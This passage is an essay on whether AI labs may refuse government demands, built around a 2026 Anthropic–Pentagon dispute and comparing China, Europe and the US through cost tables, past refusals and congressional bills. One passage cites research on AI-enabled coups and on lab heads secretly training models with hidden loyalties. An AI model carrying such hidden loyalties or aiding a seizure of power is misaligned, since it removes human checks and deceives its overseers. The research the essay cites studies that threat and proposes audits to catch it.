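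Anthropic's results don't show a loss of billions. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. However, Judge Lin's injunction limited the damage, and nobody knows what the company would have earned without the dispute.

The formula assumes that a court either stops the punishment or doesn't, but a week after Anthropic won in California, the Pentagon still classed it as a supply-chain risk under the other statute (OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026)). The formula also leaves out damage to the lab's reputation and possible losses for other companies. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends (Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026)). The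 design software company Figma, which built features for federal customers on Claude, told investors that the designation might hurt its government sales (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026)).

Accepting also has drawbacks. OpenAI faced a boycott after its Pentagon deal, and a lab may lose staff who object to military work. A lab that cares only about money should refuse when accepting would cost it more than refusing.

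This comparison of the three systems uses a hypothetical lab that sells about $10 billion a year, mostly at home, and quietly turns down a $200 million military contract. All the values below are assumptions. Military AI contracts in China and Europe are probably much smaller, but using the same contract for all three makes the other terms easier to compare.

| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
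| Lost contract | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Chance of punishment | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that no court stops it in time | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Damage | $10 billion | $500 million | $4 billion |
| Expected cost | $2.1 billion | $225 million | $1.2 billion |

The damage varies most, by a factor of twenty. The Chinese figure is a year's sales, because the internet regulator can take a chatbot off the market as it did with Didi's app. The European figure assumes that a few defence ministries stop buying. The chance of punishment in China is low because the army has many other bidders and the lab refuses quietly. If the lab refused publicly and that chance rose to 80%, the expected cost would be $7.8 billion.

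The court term varies by less than a factor of two, which understates the importance of courts because they also limit how much damage a government can attempt. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors could have cost far more than $4 billion if it had lasted, but his lawyers couldn't defend it before a judge.

### Three earlier American refusals

In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to help it monitor foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The order relied on the Protect America Act, a temporary law that came before section 702. Yahoo refused, arguing that the surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In April 2008 the secret surveillance court ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed, and the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day that would double every week. Over ten weeks,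 the fines would have totaled about $1.8 billion. Yahoo began complying in May and lost its appeal in August.

Apple did better in 2016. A magistrate judge ordered it to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone without the phone erasing itself. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work, and Apple publicly refused to comply. In March, the day before the hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay because someone else had offered a way into the phone. It dropped the case a week later. A judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile ruled for Apple in a case about a different phone, but no appeals court ever decided whether the government can force a company to write code. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI hadn't exhausted its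 own technical options before going to court.

Google's dispute over Project Maven was about a contract rather than an order. The work, which involved analyzing drone footage, was reportedly worth about $9 million at first and, according to internal emails, might grow to $250 million a year. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and some resigned. That June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The Pentagon turned to other companies, including Palantir, but didn't retaliate against Google, and in December 2022 it gave Google a share of a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

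After Maven, Google also pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as The Next Web reports. Its current principles don't rule out weapons, but they call for appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

Alex Turner, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, opposed Google's 2026 Pentagon contract from inside the company. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who leads the unit, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". Hassabis may have meant the underlying values, because the explicit ban is gone. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned over the company's military contracts (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight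 Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Employees stopped a small contract in 2018 but could not stop a large one in 2026, when rival labs had already signed.

Yahoo lost because a statute gave the government a specific power and a court was ready to enforce it with fines. Apple and Google were able to keep refusing because the government could get what it wanted without them, and neither was punished the way Anthropic was.

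### Why known refusals are a biased sample

Outsiders mostly learn about a refusal when a company thinks refusing is possible and someone makes the dispute public. Suppose American and Chinese officials each make 100 demands, and labs in each country refuse ten. If American labs take half their refusals to court or the press and Chinese labs take none, an observer counts five American refusals and no Chinese ones, even though both groups refused equally often. The observer would also count no Chinese refusals if Chinese labs thought refusing was hopeless and never tried. China's lack of public refusals therefore doesn't show that its labs agree with the state.

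Secrecy hides American refusals too. A court published a censored version of the Yahoo ruling in January 2009, but the public didn't learn the company's name until 2013. Until then, an outsider's list of American technology companies that had fought surveillance orders would have missed one of the most important cases.

In Europe, the main problem is that governments have made so few demands. Suppose defence ministries had made five requests for unrestricted use of a model and labs had accepted all five. Even if European labs refused 45% of such requests on average, they would accept five in a row about one time in twenty, so five acceptances couldn't rule out a fairly high rate of refusal. They also wouldn't show whether the law protects a lab that refuses, because none would have refused.

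The disputes that reach court are also a biased sample. The scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle when they agree on who would win, so a disproportionate share of the cases that go to trial are close. If that holds here, it isn't surprising that two courts disagreed about Anthropic, and their disagreement is a poor guide to how an ordinary refusal would end.

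The 50% chance of punishment in the worked example is probably too high for the same reason, since it came from two famous disputes. OpenAI's early decision to stay out of classified work and Apple's refusal in 2016 led to no known punishment. Including those two cases would cut the rate to one in four and the expected cost to $700 million. Refusals that never became public would presumably lower both further.

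### The likeliest outcome of each demand

The table gives the most likely outcome if a lab resists each of the five demands. High confidence means about 80% or better, medium means about 60%, and low means little better than a guess. "Law only" means the forecast comes from reading statutes, because no comparable dispute is publicly known.

| Demand | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
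| To sell at all | The army chooses another bidder. Evidence: open tenders with many bidders, but no confirmed refusal. Confidence: medium | The ministry chooses another supplier. Evidence: normal procurement practice, but no known refusal. Confidence: medium | The Pentagon buys elsewhere and leaves the lab alone. Evidence: Google in 2018; OpenAI's early absence from classified work. Confidence: high |
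| To sell without use limits | The army ignores the limits or uses another model. Evidence: tenders naming open models; Unitree's pledge. Confidence: medium | The two sides settle in private, or the lab loses the contract. Evidence: one French agreement with unpublished terms. Confidence: low | The Pentagon replaces the lab and may exclude it from defence work. Evidence: Anthropic; the deals with xAI, OpenAI and Google. Confidence: medium |
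| To hand over user data | The lab complies. Evidence: law only. Confidence: medium | The lab complies with a narrow order and challenges a broad one. Evidence: Apple in Britain; European privacy rulings. Confidence: medium | The lab complies, perhaps after losing in a secret court. Evidence: Yahoo. Confidence: high |
| To delay or withdraw a release | The lab waits and changes the model. Evidence: compulsory registration; one reported failure and second attempt. Confidence: high | The lab bargains, then complies if the Commission insists. Evidence: law only. Confidence: medium | The lab complies at once and bargains afterwards. Evidence: Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Confidence: high |
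| To alter a model or surrender its weights | The lab complies, unless the army can already download the weights. Evidence: law only. Confidence: low | The lab complies under protest and asks a court to suspend the order. Evidence: law only. Confidence: low | The lab sues and the government looks for another way. Evidence: Apple in 2016; the dropped Defense Production Act threat. Confidence: low |

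Four of the fifteen cells rest on law alone, two in China and two in Europe. A statute shows what officials are allowed to do, but they may not want to do it, and a company may have informal ways to resist. The affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent withheld their loan data from a state-backed credit agency for about two years. The police would be much harder to resist, so compliance is still the more likely outcome for user data.

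In the bottom row, the state may not need to order a lab to alter its model. If it controls the release, it can make the change a condition of selling the model. Chinese labs already adjust their chatbots to pass registration, and Anthropic trained a new filter before Washington let Fable 5 return. Anthropic was also months from selling shares, and Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, pointed out that investors now had to consider that the government could shut it down. A lab in that position has a strong reason to make the change quickly.

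### What would change these forecasts

War would make compulsion more likely everywhere. It would let governments use stronger statutes, such as section 4882 in the United States and the mobilisation law in China. It also makes judges more cautious about ruling against the government, as the D.C. Circuit was in April, although Truman lost the steel case during the Korean War.

The outcome is harder to predict when the government has no substitute for a lab's model, because it has more reason both to compromise and to compel. According to the Internet Governance Project, the Pentagon used Claude in strikes on Iran less than 24 hours after Trump's ban. Even a government hostile to the lab might accept some limits on a model it needed that much.

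Publicity helps an American lab prove retaliation and find allies. The docket of Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, but the company still lost. Publicity can also make it embarrassing for officials to back down. In China, it would probably turn a refusal that the state might have tolerated into a political offence.

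A change of government would matter most in the United States, because so much there depends on officials' discretion. A later defence secretary could withdraw the designation without waiting for a court. But the president's party is a poor guide to the outcome. The Pentagon took no action against Google in 2018, under the same president who ordered agencies to drop Claude in 2026. By then AI had become far more important to the military, and the next administration will inherit that dependence. France elects a president in April 2027, and a new government there could use the requisition law differently without amending it.

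A higher-court ruling would change what to expect in the United States when a lab insists on use limits. If the full D.C. Circuit sided with Anthropic, the Pentagon would lose its easiest way to exclude a lab for refusing terms. If the Supreme Court sided with the Pentagon, every agency could exclude such labs with less risk.

Quick relief is unlikely, according to published forecasts. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, gives an 11% chance that both designations will be formally gone by 21 May 2027. This is compatible with Morse's expectation of a rehearing, because the full court could easily take longer than six months to rule.

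FutureSearch also gives Anthropic a 5% chance of winning a new defence or intelligence contract worth at least $100 million by the same date. The forecast counts only publicly confirmed contracts, and agencies rarely disclose the value of classified ones, so the chance of a quiet reconciliation is probably higher. Anthropic's civilian government business is already growing, with a General Services Administration agreement that covers about 500 organisations.

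Forecasts of court rulings deserve particular caution. After the May hearing, Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach* reported that the judges appeared likely to rule against the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government thought the same judges were sceptical of Anthropic, and was right.

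## Should a lab be able to refuse a government?

The two sides of the Anthropic dispute agree on more than their public insults suggest. Thayer, who defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may turn down the government's business. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, tried to stop the Pentagon from punishing Anthropic. But in a speech his office published in *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026), he also said the government has a right to ignore a supplier's advice or choose another company. The two sides disagree about a lab that wants to keep the government as a customer while forbidding some lawful uses, and about what the government may do to that lab besides taking its business elsewhere.

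### Arguments against a lab's veto

Thayer's main argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but the public can't remove the head of an AI lab. He therefore thinks that accountable officials should set the terms of war, and that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His institute was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

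One reply is that elected officials have already told the Pentagon to accept suppliers' terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other associations joined, points out that since 1994 Congress has required agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, normally on commercial terms. A usage policy is arguably one of those terms. But Congress wanted faster and cheaper purchasing and probably wasn't thinking about suppliers that limit what an army may do in battle.

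Liccardo has a better reply. When the Pentagon promised to follow the law, he answered that "there is no law". He exaggerated, since the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of armed conflict all apply. But Congress hasn't said how much decision-making in a strike can be left to a model, or whether an agency may use one to combine purchased data on millions of people. A defence secretary who settles those questions alone has a weaker claim to speak for the voters.

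The accountability argument is also stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Voters can usually see a war and judge it, but they may never learn that an agency used a model to track journalists or opposition politicians. Such surveillance could make a government harder to vote out.

A military also has to know that its tools will work. Thayer says that a supplier who can withhold or alter a model, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Suppose officers are evacuating Americans from a foreign city and want to use a model to find them from phone-location data, but the supplier's policy forbids bulk tracking of Americans. Even if the supplier wrote that rule in good faith, the officers would lose time they can't spare.

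This is a strong argument against a lab that can interfere during an operation, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude Gov. It is weaker against a limit that the contract states in advance, because the military can plan around it and keep a second model ready. Labs could also disclose what they have trained a model to refuse, and give long notice before withdrawing the model. None of this would help much if only one lab could do the job, and the military would then have a fair complaint.

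Pei-Shiue Hsieh, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, is more worried about rivals. In an article translated by ChinaTalk, he argues that ethical limits influence companies and politicians only in democracies. He compares the situation to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China did not join and built up an advantage in such missiles. Hsieh asks whether the world would be safer if Anthropic's resistance succeeded, other technology companies abandoned defence work, and China got far ahead in autonomous weapons.

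For someone in Taiwan, this is a practical question. But the treaty bound the whole American government, while Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic, and its rivals took over the work within months. Hsieh's argument would be stronger against a pact among all the leading labs. The argument also depends on the weapons working. If Anthropic is right that today's models can't choose targets reliably, an army gains little by fielding the weapons first. The argument doesn't apply to Anthropic's other red line, because mass surveillance of Americans would do nothing to defend Taiwan.

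### Arguments for letting labs refuse

The simplest argument for letting a lab refuse is that people who run a company are free to decide what they will help with and to say why. This freedom has limits, because states conscript people and requisition goods in wartime. But a state normally needs a specific law to do that. In February, the Pentagon could have let a contract end.

French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, disputed that the Pentagon had retaliated. He said defence purchases will always involve uses that someone objects to, and that this doesn't make the government punitive (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026). He is right about the decision to replace Claude, but his point doesn't justify Pete Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

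Liccardo also argued that the developer knows its product best. He said that if the company that builds a fighter jet explains when to use the brakes, the government should listen. A lab has seen its model fail in ways that no customer has. But the military knows more about its own sensors and missions, and about the consequences of a mistake. The developer's knowledge seems to justify proper testing and a duty to warn more than a veto. It also has little bearing on surveillance, where the main concern is how a working model would be used.

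The trade associations' brief is mostly about harm to other companies. Contractors use Claude to write and test software, and often can't tell afterwards which lines it wrote. They have to determine whether Claude was used in any of their work for the Pentagon, which is much harder than determining whether they sold it Claude. The associations expect that if an agency can turn a disagreement over terms into a security finding, technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk.

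Some people with no obvious sympathy for Anthropic shared this concern. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, said he wanted all the American AI companies "in our toolbox" (NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*). A group of defence, business and technology leaders wrote to Congress that using the designation against an American company set "a dangerous precedent" (Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic*).

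So far, the Pentagon hasn't run short of suppliers. It announced agreements with eight technology companies nine days after the associations filed their brief. The damage may instead be that companies keep selling but stop asking for limits. Google's weaker terms may be an early sign of that.

A lab's refusal might also protect people from their own government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and the officials who keep the state running. A coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing much of their work. A lab could restore part of the check by refusing to let its model help.

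This is probably the best argument for letting labs refuse, but it doesn't support a general corporate veto. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that the heads of AI companies could secretly train models to be loyal to them. They therefore propose audits for hidden loyalties and rules against AI helping in a coup, which would restrict labs as well as governments. A single lab's refusal also achieves little if a rival will supply a similar model without limits, as xAI apparently did in February.

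### Should legislatures set the limits?

Duffy thinks neither side should settle this in a contract. She argues that a company's terms of service shouldn't define how AI may be used in war or surveillance, because "that is a job for Congress". She complains that private negotiators currently set the terms without democratic input, and that the terms may not survive a change in politics.

A statute would bind every supplier, including labs that never asked for limits. It would also narrow existing contracts without renegotiation, because a term allowing "any lawful use" would no longer cover a use that Congress had made unlawful.

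The obvious objection is that Congress is slow. Liccardo himself said that Americans had waited 30 years for a basic data privacy law. Detailed rules may also go out of date, so *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) suggests that a strict law on autonomous weapons should expire after a year or two unless Congress renews it.

Congress would also need to find out whether the military was obeying. A law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess its AI models, but gives it until January 2028 to finish assessing the major ones. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer users.

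The Pentagon says its guidelines already prohibit using AI for mass surveillance or letting it decide by itself to kill someone, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is looser than this suggests. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean that a person assesses the situation and deploys a weapon that then operates autonomously. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon twice, but the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. The executive can also rewrite the policy without Congress, and on 5 June President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update it.

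### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress proposed various measures in 2026. Most deal with how the military uses AI, and only two deal directly with how the Pentagon treats its suppliers.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Liccardo's amendment to the Defense Production Act | Stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse certain dangerous uses of their technology | A House committee rejected it, 16–25, in March |
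| AI Guardrails Act | Require human authorisation for lethal autonomous strikes; ban AI for domestic mass surveillance and nuclear launches | Elissa Slotkin introduced it in March |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Ban offensive fully autonomous weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and AI for targeting or launching nuclear weapons | Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June |
| HALO Act | Make a named commander accountable for each use of an autonomous weapon, and limit where and when it can attack | Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June |
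| Senate defence bill | Require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a way to stop them; ban AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | A committee finished it on 10 June; a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July |
| House defence bill | Make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year | The House passed it, 216–212 |
| Whitesides amendment to the House defence bill | Give American suppliers with a security clearance notice of a supply-chain finding and a chance to respond | George Whitesides offered it in committee |
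| Bipartisan Senate bill on AI contractors | Create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors | Senators proposed it in October |

The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office, argues that some military decisions must stay with people however well AI performs. Slotkin expected the Senate committee to put her proposed limits into its defence bill (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee mostly used a different Democratic text, from Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The committee also left out the ban on nuclear targeting in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's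 office.

The committee's bill wouldn't have given Anthropic what it wanted on weapons. It requires records of how a weapon selected its targets and directs the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions. But it largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The administration has also proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds, which would make the checks much less useful.

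The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, is stricter in some ways. A drone that lost contact with its operator wouldn't be allowed to choose a new target by itself. It could presumably still attack a particular group of tanks that the operator had already selected, but not search for any tank of the same model. Armies want autonomous drones partly because enemies jam their communications, so this rule would make the drones less useful to them.

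Liccardo's amendment would have protected suppliers most directly, but it failed on a party-line vote. One Republican objected that Congress hadn't yet worked out its approach to AI. The parties had shown some agreement earlier, in the last week of February, when the senior Republican and Democrat on two Senate defence panels privately urged Anthropic and the Pentagon to settle and asked the Pentagon to extend its deadline (Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026)).

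The Whitesides amendment, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, is more modest. It would have given Anthropic, which had the necessary clearance, the hearing that Judge Lin found it was owed, but it wouldn't have stopped officials who had already decided to punish the company.

The October bill is stronger on reporting than on restrictions, since its guidance for contractors would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would mostly help Congress learn what the Pentagon is doing with commercial models.

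The defence authorisation act is the most likely route to a law because Congress passes one nearly every year. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the 2026 bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, according to MeriTalk, so AI wasn't the main obstacle. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

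On 8 December the U.S. House of Representatives produced a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Both chambers still have to pass a final version. The table describes the earlier House and Senate bills, and the negotiators could change or drop any provision in them.

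### What the public thinks

Liccardo cited a Gallup survey in which Americans favoured keeping government rules for AI safety, even if that meant slower development, by about eight to one. Support was 79% among Republicans and 89% among Democrats. This is good evidence that people want rules, but the question wasn't about the Pentagon or who should set limits on military use. Someone could easily support strict safety rules and still think a company shouldn't tell an army what to do.

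A useful poll would ask about each possible decision-maker separately, because a majority could answer yes to both "Should Anthropic be able to refuse?" and "Should Congress ban this use?" It would also have to ask about weapons and surveillance separately. The surge in Claude downloads after the dispute isn't conclusive evidence of public opinion, because people who download an app aren't a representative sample of voters.

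### Do the arguments hold in China and Europe?

Thayer's accountability argument depends on voters being able to remove the people in charge. Chinese voters can't remove Xi Jinping, so the argument gives his government no special authority over a lab. The other two arguments don't depend on elections. The Chinese army also needs reliable tools, and a Chinese official could make Hsieh's argument in reverse by pointing out that American labs have given up their limits.

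An unelected government still has to defend its people. If a Chinese lab refused to help with air defence, the people at risk would have had no say in the lab's decision or the government's. But a Chinese lab that refused to help with surveillance would have a stronger moral case than an American lab that did the same, because Chinese citizens have few other ways to stop their government from watching them. The Chinese lab would also have far less legal protection.

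European governments are elected, so they can use Thayer's argument against a European lab. They can use it more easily against an American lab, whose executives don't answer to European voters. But the argument also works against the US government when it cuts off European users. The Europeans who lost access to Fable 5 in June had no vote in electing the government that made it unavailable.

Elections also don't justify everything an elected government does. If a president used AI to ignore the courts or prevent the next election, having won the last one wouldn't justify it. In that situation, which is the one that worries Davidson and his co-authors, a lab would be refusing to help him escape accountability.

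### Do good motives make a veto legitimate?

Many people who defend Anthropic's refusal agree with its two red lines, but they might not like Elon Musk's refusal over Crimea. In September 2022 he turned down an emergency request to turn on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He may have sincerely wanted to prevent escalation, but Ukraine had no say in his decision and no comparable service to switch to.

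Good motives are therefore a poor basis for a veto. Outsiders can't verify them, and they can change with the company's leadership or its market, as Google's abandoned weapons pledge shows. It seems fairer to judge a lab by how it refuses. The customer should know the limits before it buys and have time to find another supplier. The lab shouldn't make new decisions in the middle of an operation.

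Anthropic does fairly well by this standard, since it stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch providers. But Emil Michael claimed that officers would have had to call the company for an exception. If he is right, Anthropic's executives would have been making case-by-case decisions about military operations, and Thayer's objection to a private veto would apply to them too.
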